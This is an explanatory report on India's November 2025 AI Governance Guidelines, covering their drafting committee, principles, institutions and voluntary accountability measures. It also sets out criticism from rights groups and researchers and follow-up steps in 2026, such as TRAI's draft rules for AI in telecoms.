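# Criticism of India's 2025 AI governance guidelines and Balaraman Ravindran's defence of them

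## What do the guidelines say, and who wrote them?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document on the development and use of artificial intelligence in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025, ahead of an international AI summit in New Delhi the following February. They contain principles, recommendations to government and advice to companies, but create no new legal duties. Officials have since begun to discuss a legal framework for AI companies. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised on 8 October 2026 to release a consultation paper within a month, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

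Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines. He heads the department of data science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* also lists him as chair of the government subcommittee that wrote an earlier draft and as a member of the Reserve Bank of India committee whose principles the guidelines adapt.

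### From advisory group to published text

In 2023, the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, to develop a regulatory framework for AI suited to India. A subcommittee under Ravindran took on the governance guidelines on 9 November 2023. Its members included Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT.

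While the subcommittee was at work, the government briefly tried a much stricter approach. In March 2024 it issued an advisory directing companies, with immediate effect, to get official permission before deploying certain AI models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) recounts that the government withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued a new one. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the original advisory was the result of another agency's influence, not the IT ministry's own idea. Amlan Mohanty later joined the drafting committee.

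The IT ministry released the subcommittee's draft report for public comment on 7 January 2025. Comments closed on 27 February, a month later than first announced. *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by the US–India business forum USISPF, summarises the draft as eight principles, an analysis of risks across an AI system's life cycle, and a preference for applying existing laws over writing new ones. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals, according to its *India AI Governance Guidelines*. In July 2025 it formed a new drafting committee to review them and write the final text.

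That committee had eleven people, counting its lead writer. Alongside Ravindran sat Ghosh, Sharma and Mohanty, the last as a non-resident fellow of NITI Aayog, and Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal. The guidelines list another member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, while the official press release, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), gives her post as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. Officials filled the other five places:

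- Abhishek Singh, additional secretary at the IT ministry and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission
- Kavita Bhatia, the mission's chief operating officer
- Abhishek Aggarwal of the IT ministry
- Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications
- Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI, the lead writer

Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had all served on the earlier subcommittee, so in part they were revising their own work.

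### What changed after the consultation

Accounts differ on how far the final text departs from the draft. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) treats the guidelines as a way to implement the January recommendations. A news report from the day of publication, which survives as LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), describes a significantly changed document. According to the report, the committee put less weight on minimising risk and more on promoting innovation within guardrails, and it removed much of the groundwork by NITI Aayog and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that the draft had relied on.

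Each account fits a different part of the text. The committee kept the subcommittee's legal approach, which favoured existing laws, voluntary commitments from industry and coordination across ministries. But it replaced the draft's eight principles with seven adapted from a Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance.

The committee also changed the institutions that the subcommittee had proposed. According to a Hindustan Times report that SFIT Library (2025) reposted, the subcommittee wanted a coordinating group of government and non-government members, with a technical secretariat inside the IT ministry. The committee instead proposed a group of public bodies only, moved outside experts to a separate advisory committee, and gave much of the technical work to the AI Safety Institute, a government body for research and testing.

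Both texts propose a national database of AI incidents, or cases in which an AI system has caused harm. The subcommittee wanted to require public bodies to report incidents from the start and let companies choose whether to. In the final text, the committee proposes encouraging organisations to report, without the threat of penalties.

The subcommittee had also suggested a sub-group to work on the proposed Digital India Act. In its comments on the draft, the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, pointed out that the ministry had earlier discussed this act as a replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act). The Centre asked what had happened to the proposal. The committee recommends amending the IT Act instead.

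### The seven sutras

The guidelines have four parts: principles, recommendations, an action plan, and practical guidance for companies and regulators. The committee calls its principles sutras, a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules, and means them to apply across all sectors and technologies:

1. *Trust is the foundation.* Without trust, the benefits of AI will not arrive at scale.
2. *People first.* Humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems.
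3. *Innovation over restraint.* Governance should actively encourage the adoption of AI.
4. *Fairness and equity.* Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
5. *Accountability.* Developers and deployers should remain visible, and their responsibility should depend on their function, the risk of harm and the care required of them.
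6. *Understandable by design.* Users and regulators should get clear explanations of a system, to the extent technically feasible.
7. *Safety, resilience and sustainability.* Systems should be robust, detect anomalies early and use resources efficiently.

The title of the third sutra omits a qualifier that appears in the full rule: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, this means that if two policies do equally well on safety, fairness and other concerns, a regulator should pick the one that leaves more room for innovation. If one of them would allow more harm, other things are not equal and the rule does not apply. The word "responsible" narrows the rule further, because the committee adds that innovators should aim to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm.

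The committee gives no method for judging when other things are equal. Its advice to regulators in the fourth part is more concrete. They should prioritise real and present harm and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, look for the least burdensome instrument that works, and avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". The permission requirement of March 2024 was one such approval.

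### The six pillars

The committee groups its recommendations under six "pillars". Two of them, *infrastructure* and *capacity building*, concern adoption. The committee wants wider access to data and computing power, and AI built into India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment system. By its count, more than 38,000 graphics processors were available to startups and researchers at subsidised rates by the end of August 2025. It also recommends training for officials, police and prosecutors, and public campaigns about the risks and uses of AI.

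Under *policy and regulation*, the committee concludes that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. For instance, the IT Act and the criminal code cover the use of deepfakes to impersonate people, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act) governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. But the committee sees an "urgent need" to review the law for gaps. One example is the statute against prenatal sex selection, because people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus. Another is the IT Act's category of "intermediary", which includes telecom providers, search engines and even cyber cafes. Intermediaries are immune from liability for unlawful third-party content if they do not modify it, and the committee doubts that this immunity extends to many systems that generate or modify content themselves.

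*Risk mitigation* covers a proposed India-specific classification of risks, based on evidence of actual harm, and an incident database to supply that evidence. It also covers voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. Another part is what the committee calls a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design so that the system enforces them. The committee wants a human to be able to review or override the output for critical decisions. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automated checks.

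*Accountability* is based on graded liability, meaning that an actor's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care taken. Companies should also offer visible complaint channels in several languages and publish reports on the risks of their systems, though they may send any sensitive parts of these reports to regulators confidentially.

### Who does what

The sixth pillar, *institutions*, leaves enforcement with existing sectoral regulators. Each would monitor harms, issue rules and enforce the law in its own industry, such as the Reserve Bank in finance and the Telecom Regulatory Authority in telecommunications. Rai (2026) reports in *TRAI & AI* that on 30 October 2026 the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems.

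The IT ministry leads on AI as a whole, promoting adoption and giving regulatory guidance. The committee proposes placing a small permanent body, the AI Governance Group, above the separate agencies and under the Principal Scientific Adviser. Its suggested members include the IT, home and external affairs ministries, NITI Aayog, the competition and data protection authorities, and the sectoral regulators. The group would coordinate policy, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines to hold firms to the laws that apply to them. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group, with specialists in fields such as machine learning, law, public administration and national security.

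The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge. The law firm JSA (2025) describes the institute's role as "technical validation", in contrast to the sectoral regulators' "domain enforcement". The institute would assess risks, test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The committee's list of functions includes no power to compel a company to submit a model for testing, or to penalise a company.

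These bodies took time to form. The committee describes the AI Safety Institute as "recently established", but Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) still referred in February 2026 to "ongoing efforts" to establish both the institute and the AI Governance Group. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by late April the government had set up the group under a longer name, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, with a separate expert committee to advise it.

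### The action plan

The committee sorts its proposals into three stages.

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Short term | Set up the AI Governance Group and its expert committee; develop a risk classification for India; analyse gaps in the law and suggest amendments; adopt voluntary frameworks; work out who is liable for what; publish a circular listing the laws that apply to AI; prepare the incident database and complaint channels |
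| Medium term | Publish common standards, for example on content authentication, fairness and cybersecurity; open the incident database; amend laws where needed; pilot regulatory sandboxes in high-risk fields |
| Long term | Keep the framework under review; adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities; take part in international standard-setting; run exercises to anticipate future risks |

In the guidelines, a regulatory sandbox is a limited setting in which a firm can test new technology with some legal immunity, provided that it publishes what it tested, the safeguards it applied and the risks it observed. The committee sets no dates for the three stages. The closest it comes to a deadline is saying that the IT ministry "may" publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months.

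### Legal force

The guidelines have no legal force, because Parliament did not enact them and the ministry did not issue them as rules under a statute. They are a committee's recommendations, which the ministry released and the Press Information Bureau describes as a "foundational reference" for policymakers, researchers and industry. The committee wants the government to "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but these recommendations would bind companies only if the government or a regulator turned them into rules. The committee describes voluntary measures as "not legally binding" and expects that some may become mandatory as the industry matures.

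Existing laws still bind AI companies, though the DPDP Act, one of the laws the committee relies on, still lacked implementing rules when the committee wrote. The ministry was separately pursuing binding rules, and in November 2025 it was consulting on an amendment to the IT Rules that would require labels on AI-generated content on social media. By 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed new IT Rules on AI-generated and deepfake content among the government's existing measures.

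In the guidelines, the committee considers a dedicated AI law unnecessary "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks", but it lists adopting new laws among the long-term steps.

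## Can voluntary measures work without penalties?

Courts cannot enforce a voluntary code, so the committee plans to reward firms that adopt safeguards and to expose the others to scrutiny by regulators, competitors and the public. Much of this plan follows a paper on AI self-regulation that Mohanty wrote for Ravindran's centre, CeRAI, in April 2025, three months before the ministry formed the drafting committee. Ravindran commented on a draft of the paper.

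### Incentives and scrutiny

The committee gives four examples of incentives for firms that adopt voluntary safeguards. These firms could get access to regulatory sandboxes, public recognition from the government through certificates, ratings or endorsements, and technical help such as toolkits and playbooks. The committee also wants venture capital to go to firms with responsible practices, but it does not explain how the government would steer private investors.

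In his paper, Mohanty says self-regulation is unlikely to work without adequate market incentives, and he considers financial ones arguably the most important. He suggests writing voluntary commitments into public procurement contracts and making IndiaAI Mission grants conditional on them. Neither idea is among the committee's four examples. The closest measure in MeitY's guidelines is a proposed tax rebate for small businesses on certified AI products, which might give vendors a reason to seek certification. Mohanty also points out that incentives become harder to design as the number of target firms grows, and the committee addresses its guidance to anyone who develops or deploys AI in India.

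For accountability, the committee lists six mechanisms, the same six as in Mohanty's paper:

- *Transparency reports.* Firms publish impact assessments, steps taken to reduce risk, or the results of red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on a system.
- *Self-certification.* Firms have auditors or standards bodies validate their results.
- *Internal policies.* Firms write their commitments into their terms of service.
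- *Committee hearings.* Regulators and parliamentary bodies question firms about their voluntary compliance.
- *Peer monitoring.* Competitors and civil society groups watch for violations and report them.
- *Techno-legal measures.* Firms build compliance into the design of their systems.

Hearings and peer monitoring work only if outsiders can see what a firm has done, but the firm decides what goes into its transparency report. Public promises may be easier to enforce. The committee says the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers misleading advertisements about an AI service's reliability or performance, so a firm that falsely advertises its safeguards could face a legal penalty even though the safeguards were optional.

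### The argument over self-regulation

Mohanty defended the approach a week after publication, telling the German broadcaster DW that India's guidelines favour voluntary measures, while the EU's AI Act sets strict obligations for each class of risk. He said this gives developers "more freedom to innovate while managing AI risks responsibly". In his paper he adds that industry has the technical expertise to write workable standards, that voluntary codes are easier to adapt, and that they let regulators concentrate on high-risk cases. Voluntary efforts also give policymakers evidence about where binding rules are needed.

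The paper draws on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts. Mohanty found broad support for self-regulation in government and industry but scepticism in civil society, where critics called it self-serving and unlikely to change harmful behaviour. Many of these critics saw some use for it if binding rules ran alongside it. Mohanty, who once led public policy for Google in India, discloses that he consults for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings.

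Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity expert, made the most direct objection: "There are no legal consequences if stakeholders do not follow the said guidelines" (quoted in Krishnan, 2025, *India charts its own course on AI regulation*). Duggal wants a dedicated AI law that settles liability, accountability and transparency and grants AI systems conditional legal personality. He is right that the guidelines carry no penalties, but a firm that ignores them can still be penalised if it breaks other laws. His objection therefore matters most for harmful conduct that no existing law forbids.

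In *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Malhotra (2025), a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, cites corruption at the now-defunct Medical Council of India and the Satyam and Nirav Modi financial scandals as failures of self-regulation. These are imperfect comparisons, since the Medical Council had statutory powers and both frauds broke existing laws. The voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are a closer comparison. By Malhotra's account, a 2024 assessment in *MIT Technology Review* credited the pledges with more red-teaming and watermarking, but found glaring failures on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent, and environmental impact.

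Malhotra does not reject voluntary commitments outright, but thinks they stand a chance only under five conditions:

- a competitive market
- innovation directed at social goals
- risk assessment that also covers harms such as job losses and environmental damage
- disclosure backed by independent audits
- access to redress for people whom AI harms

The first condition matters to the committee's plan because reputational pressure is weak if customers can't switch to another company. Malhotra cites a market study by the Competition Commission of India, which found that a few large companies dominate several levels of the country's AI industry.

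The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was one of two organisations that had raised related concerns about the January 2025 draft. It told the ministry that voluntary measures are only as effective as industry's intention and ability to comply. It expected contracts to settle many questions of liability and did not want more regulation across the board. It proposed treating each use of AI like other products in the same field, so a diagnostic system might face the kind of review that prescription drugs do. The committee's final text is close to this position. It leaves rules to sectoral regulators and says that high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards.

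The Centre for Internet & Society asked for audits alongside transparency commitments, and for rights and means of redress alongside developers' responsibilities. In its survey of AI in Indian healthcare, 77 per cent of healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of technology companies reported auditing or evaluating their data privacy and security measures, which suggests that audits are feasible. These checks are narrower than testing whether a model's decisions are accurate or fair. The committee's recommendations include third-party audits as one of several voluntary options.

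The committee's main reply to all these critics is that voluntary compliance is a first step, after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary". Mohanty reports a tacit understanding that the government will introduce binding rules if self-regulation fails, but the committee does not specify what level of harm or non-compliance would trigger them. Some executives told Mohanty that they would take part only if the frameworks were purely voluntary, so the prospect of binding rules may discourage some firms from signing up, though it may also push others to behave well.

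### Who could impose obligations?

The committee goes beyond voluntary action by proposing to "mandate" complaint channels and "impose obligations" on developers, deployers and users in proportion to their function and the risk of harm. It does not say which body should do either.

Parliament could do both by passing a law. The IT ministry could make rules under an existing statute, within its limits, and a sectoral regulator could bind the firms it supervises. The AI Governance Group is in a weaker position because the committee proposes no statutory powers for it. This is a problem for products outside any regulated industry. For example, the committee lists four statutes that may apply to discrimination by AI recruitment tools, but no regulator that would supervise the tools.

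The government had shown little interest in making compliance compulsory. According to Mohanty's paper, Jitin Prasada, minister of state for electronics and IT, told Parliament in December 2024 that the government aimed to encourage organisations "to follow good practices voluntarily". The compliance schedule was not a firm commitment either, since the ministry "may" publish it. The committee's wording does not make clear whether the nine to twelve months were for publishing the schedule or for complying with it. Either way, the period ended in early November 2026.

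Malhotra criticises the guidelines for leaving out this detail on redress. Companies that deploy AI would decide how to set up their complaint committees, what procedures to follow and what remedies to offer. The drafting committee asks for visible complaint channels in several languages, a response within a reasonable time and protection from retaliation. But it sets no deadline, names no remedy and provides no appeal to anyone outside the company. If the company rejects a complaint, the user has only existing law to rely on.

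### Graded liability and first-time errors

Under graded liability, a company that trains a general model, a hospital that deploys it and a doctor who uses it would each carry a different share of responsibility. The committee presents this as a principle to develop further. It does not define levels of risk, say how much care is enough, or explain who must prove that a party took too little care.

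Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, considers the guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. In *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) objects that the committee blames weak enforcement of existing laws but offers nothing of substance to improve it. He also reads the guidelines as recommending graded penalties while warning that accountability could stifle innovation. However, the committee grades responsibility and proposes no scale of penalties, so the guidelines offer even less than Sinha suggests. The committee does propose guidance notes alongside its circular on the laws that apply to AI. These could help firms that want to comply and regulators unsure of their powers, but they add no staff or sanctions.

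The committee also discusses leniency, reasoning that AI systems are probabilistic and can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. It notes that the Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors, but does not extend this stance to other sectors. It leaves enforcement strategy to each regulator, adding that the rule of law is paramount and that enforcement should prevent harm while leaving room for responsible innovation.

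### Reporting incidents without penalties

Under the committee's design, sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could run local incident databases in a common format, and a national system would query them. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report incidents under protocols that protect confidentiality. The promise of no penalties is meant to keep firms from hiding their failures for fear of being punished for reporting them.

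*A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability*, in the Chennai newspaper DT Next, notes that the committee proposes no dedicated authority with the power to investigate reports or act on them. Existing agencies could do so, but experts, most of them unnamed in the article, warned of confusion over jurisdiction. Critics suggested an AI ombudsman or a national regulator with investigative powers.

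The committee answers that the database is for learning and that regulators enforce the law separately. But the separation is incomplete, because a regulator might run a local database itself. A workable system needs a rule on whether a regulator that learns of an offence from a penalty-free report may open a case, and the committee does not provide one. Allowing such cases would give companies a reason to stay silent, while forbidding them could let a report shield an offender.

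Malhotra wants reporting to be mandatory, transparent and open to the public. The committee wants to base its risk classification on harm, but a voluntary database will probably miss the companies with the most to hide and so understate that harm. India already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours, under 2022 directions from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. The committee says this rule covers AI systems in cloud services, financial technology and critical infrastructure. The rule would not cover a wrong medical or credit decision that involved no security breach.

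In response to the January draft, the Centre for Internet & Society wanted risk assessments before deployment as well as a database, because a database records harm only after it has happened. It also doubted that public bodies, which often buy their AI systems, would know enough about those systems to report risks well. The final text lets a wider range of people report, but includes no general duty to assess a system before using it.

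### Building the rules into the technology

Techno-legal measures seem to offer a way around weak enforcement, because no one has to inspect a system that cannot break the rules. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. DEPA records a person's consent as a digital token, and data can move only if the token is valid. The committee considers adapting DEPA to AI training, so that developers could use personal data only with permission and auditors could trace that use.

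The committee acknowledges that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that controlling training data does little to govern what the model does afterwards. It therefore also wants bias audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific regulation.

In response to the January draft, the Internet Governance Project argued that tools such as watermarks and platform labels may not address bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. The Centre for Internet & Society, which also criticised the draft, asked whether central and state governments had the capacity for the techno-legal approach, and what would happen to people without internet access. It pointed to a blockchain land registry in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

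Engineers can encode a consent requirement because the law defines consent, but they cannot encode "fair lending" until someone decides which differences between borrowers are unfair. If adopting the technology is voluntary, a firm can also avoid the built-in rule by choosing another design.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan through a bank's app, and the bank's AI model refuses her because it has confused her with a borrower who defaulted.

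A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has some legal duties even if it ignores the guidelines. The committee cites the Reserve Bank's Digital Lending Guidelines of 2022, which require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. It says regulators now expect these requirements to include disclosure and fairness audits for AI credit scoring, but does not say that they already do. The DPDP Act, once in force, would govern the bank's use of an applicant's data and let the Data Protection Board investigate misuse of AI profiling. Consumer law covers deficient services, but the committee's financial example is the mis-selling of products, and it is less clear that a refused applicant could use it.

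The Reserve Bank is the authority most likely to penalise the bank. But banks are allowed to decline applicants, so the Reserve Bank would need to find a breach of its rules, such as a lack of transparency. A penalty would also not give the shopkeeper her loan. If the model had rejected her because of her caste or sex, the committee's table of AI harms would be little help, because it lists laws against discrimination in hiring but has no entry for lending.

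The guidelines would give the applicant a complaint channel in her own language, a person able to override the model, and a published report on the model's risks. They would also give the bank a way to report incidents without penalty. These measures could help her a great deal if the bank adopted them, and an incident database might reveal a pattern that no single applicant can see. If the bank adopted none of them, it would face no penalty unless the Reserve Bank had made the same measures compulsory. Leniency for first-time errors is also a problem, because one faulty matching rule could affect thousands of applicants before anyone noticed, and the committee does not say whether that would count as a single first-time error.

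Yash Shah, head of the software company Momentum91, used a similar case to praise the guidelines. He told DW that a Bengaluru start-up could deploy an AI model for loan decisions faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. Part of that speed comes from skipping checks that might have caught the shopkeeper's problem.

### What followed in 2026

The telecom regulator, TRAI, has gone furthest in turning the committee's ideas into specific duties. In September 2026 its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, called for risk assessments, records of AI decisions, testing before deployment and human oversight of high-impact systems (The Pioneer, *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI*, 2026). TRAI's draft guidelines of 30 October are meant to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in telecoms (IANS, *TRAI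 releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks*, 2026).

Under the draft, each operator would need a board-approved AI policy and a governance and safety committee under a senior executive. The committee would review AI systems at least once a year (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Operators would classify their systems as high, medium or low risk and test them for accuracy, fairness and reliability before use. A system that manages network traffic might count as high-risk, and a chatbot for routine queries as lower-risk.

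TRAI proposed making some incident reporting mandatory, whereas the committee's model is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* describes four levels of severity. Operators would have to report incidents at the top two levels to the regulator, and keep central records of AI incidents and of consumer complaints about AI. When TRAI published the proposals, they were not binding, and it had not yet defined the levels or set reporting deadlines. It took comments until 27 November.

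TRAI would also make operators directly answerable for failures of the AI they use, including systems they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). This approach to liability is simpler because a customer or regulator would not first have to work out each company's share of the blame. The operator could still try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract, much as the Internet Governance Project had expected.

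Outside telecoms, liability has become a more pressing question as companies adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. By September 2026, incidents involving agents had revived the debate in India over binding oversight and independent testing, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). On 30 October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a guide to liability for agents. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) reports that the guide outlines how to divide responsibility among AI developers, service providers and the businesses that use agents. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper, open for industry feedback, on how existing legal doctrines apply when several vendors' systems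 act together. The guide may help companies write better contracts, but it gives people harmed by an agent no new legal claim.

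## Do the guidelines protect people's rights?

The guidelines also give people no new legal claim against the government, even though police forces and welfare departments use AI. This is one of the main complaints of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights organisation in New Delhi. It wants AI policy to be based on constitutional rights and to hold the state to the highest standard.

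### The Internet Freedom Foundation's demands

In its March 2025 submission on the draft, the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) relied on the constitutional guarantees of equality (Article 14), free expression (Article 19), and life and personal liberty (Article 21). Constitutional rights traditionally bind public bodies, but IFF argued that Supreme Court rulings also apply them to powerful private actors. It asked for laws requiring external audits and impact assessments, and for stricter rules on systems used in policing or welfare than on simple chatbots. It also wanted protection against proxy discrimination, in which a system disadvantages people through data that correlates with their caste or religion, such as a surname or an address. IFF wanted rules for gig work too, because algorithms allocate the tasks and set the pay.

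IFF criticised the consultation itself. The ministry had first allowed only 20 days for comments, which it took through an online form, and the document was in English. IFF asked for public hearings, the use of several languages and publication of every submission.

Three weeks after the final text came out, IFF responded in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. It read the third sutra, "innovation over restraint", as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are unsure, which could turn people who depend on state services into test subjects. The sutra is narrower than that, since it applies only when other things are equal. But the committee also tells regulators to prioritise "real and present harm", and a new welfare system has no record of harm yet. Access Now's *Comments on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report* (2025) had asked for a more proactive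 approach at the draft stage.

IFF objects on constitutional grounds that the committee writes about ethics but seldom about fundamental rights. The committee lists constitutional provisions among the laws it reviewed, but its annexes on applicable law cover only statutes, regulations and guidelines. The omission takes no rights away, because courts can still apply the Constitution to any government system. But IFF worries that officials may treat an unfair system as a lapse in responsible innovation when it is in fact illegal.

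In February 2026 the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, published a longer critique, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. They object that the committee promises to protect vulnerable groups without discussing the specific harms that religious minorities, oppressed castes, Indigenous communities and sexual minorities face. They add that to challenge a biased hiring tool under existing law, a rejected job applicant would have to find out that an algorithm was involved, gather evidence of bias, and establish whether the employer or the developer was at fault.

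The final text met few of IFF's demands in full:

| Demand | Final text |
|---|---|
| Grounding in constitutional rights | No. It relies on the sutras and existing statutes |
| Binding duties for high-risk systems | No. Such systems "may require additional safeguards" |
| Rules that vary with risk | Partly. It proposes a risk classification for India |
| Independent audits | Partly. Audits are a voluntary option |
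| Protection against discrimination | Partly. It asks for fair outcomes but requires no tests and does not mention proxies |
| Limits on state surveillance | No |
| Independent oversight bodies | No |
| Seats for affected communities | No |

IFF did welcome some improvements, including the clearer plan for institutions and the repeated acknowledgement that AI can cause harm. It also preferred the final wording on certifying content to the draft wording, which it had read as a call to fingerprint AI-generated material with identity markers.

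### Independence and representation

IFF says the AI Governance Group, its expert committee and the AI Safety Institute would all be under the IT ministry's influence, with no statutory independence, guaranteed resources or power to halt a harmful system. IFF overstates the ministry's role in the governance group, which the Principal Scientific Adviser would chair, but the ministry would appoint the expert committee, and the safety institute belongs to its IndiaAI Mission. IFF's broader point holds because the governance group would consist entirely of public bodies, and the guidelines would not give it the power to stop another part of government from using a system.

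MeitY's guidelines reserve no place on the expert committee for civil society or for people affected by AI systems. They mainly give civil society groups the job of monitoring companies' voluntary commitments.

The ministry's later consultations drew similar complaints. On 30 March 2026 it proposed further changes to its rules for online platforms and allowed 15 days for comment, according to NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026). Activists then said that few civil society groups attended a consultation meeting. IFF noted that company representatives attended it too, although industry had already had a separate meeting (The Federal's *Activists slam MeitY's IT Rules consultation with 'spare' civil society participation*).

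In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, confirmed to the upper house of Parliament that the guidelines introduce no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. He added that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). But the guidelines have no legal force, so they cannot prohibit a deployment. Any restriction has to come from a law or a regulator, and police forces have no sectoral regulator.

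### IT for Change on markets, gender and caste

IT for Change, a non-profit that works on technology and society, is more concerned with who gains from AI. Its researchers Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami spoke to the journalist Saumya Kalia for *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* around the time of the February 2026 summit. They call India's policy "market-first" because the government subsidises computing power, opens public datasets to companies and offers tax incentives to speed up adoption. They do not consider adoption a public good in itself.

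The committee disagrees and says AI tools with voice and multilingual support are already widening access in farming, health and education, though it gives no figures on who benefits.

On caste and gender, Gurumurthy and Chami start from a constitutional right to equality that includes affirmative action as well as freedom from discrimination. They say Indian law does not address AI systems that profile or harm whole groups, such as women or a caste community. Individual complaints may not reveal such harm, because a woman whose application is rejected cannot see how the system treated other applicants. They want AI systems checked continuously after launch, since a single certificate would miss harms that appear only in use. They also want a law covering all sectors, further laws for particular sectors, and new bodies to enforce them.

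The committee also recommends regular monitoring in critical sectors, so on this point the two sides differ mainly over whether it should be compulsory. They disagree more about economic questions. Gurumurthy and Chami want AI policy to cover data workers, farmers and communities displaced by data centres, while the committee concentrates on how systems are developed and used.

### Rights, duties and recommendations

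The committee addresses many of the subjects that rights groups raise, but whether its proposals protect anyone depends on their legal status. A right would let a person demand something and challenge a refusal before a court or another authority, and a duty would bind the organisation that uses an AI system. A recommendation does neither until the government or a regulator acts on it.

- *Fairness and equity* is a principle, and therefore a recommendation. Any enforceable right against discrimination comes from existing law.
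- *People first* is also a principle, and it gives no one a right to have a human decide their case.
- *Protection of vulnerable groups* is a recommendation to the authors of the future risk classification. The committee discusses children's exposure to recommendation engines and women's exposure to sexual deepfakes.
- *Human oversight* is a recommendation to create a duty. The committee wants the government to "require" it, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure.
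- *Grievance channels* are another recommended duty. They come closest to a right, because a person could use one directly, but the committee does not guarantee a remedy.

The committee argues that the guidelines need not go further because existing laws already provide the rights, and regulators need to enforce those laws better. This argument is most convincing where a law bans an outcome however it happens, as with some forms of discrimination in hiring. It is weaker where people don't know that an algorithm decided their case, or where the law exempts the organisation that used the algorithm.

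### The state's own use of AI

The committee addresses its advice to anyone who develops or deploys AI, including government departments, but creates no special obligations for those departments. IFF wanted public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for algorithmic harms. In its survey of other countries, the committee describes New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments for public agencies, but it does not propose an Indian equivalent.

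In its recommendations, the committee treats police mostly as investigators who need training and tools to deal with AI-enabled crime, and says much less about police as users of AI. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, the Delhi Police acquired a facial recognition system to find missing children. An *Indian Express* investigation in 2019 then revealed that the force also held photo datasets of "habitual protesters". The two organisations say that Indian police use this technology without a judge's prior approval or independent oversight. They want a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition for mass surveillance. Under the guidelines, each ministry would govern AI in its own field, so the Home Ministry, which already controls the Delhi Police, would also govern the force's use of AI.

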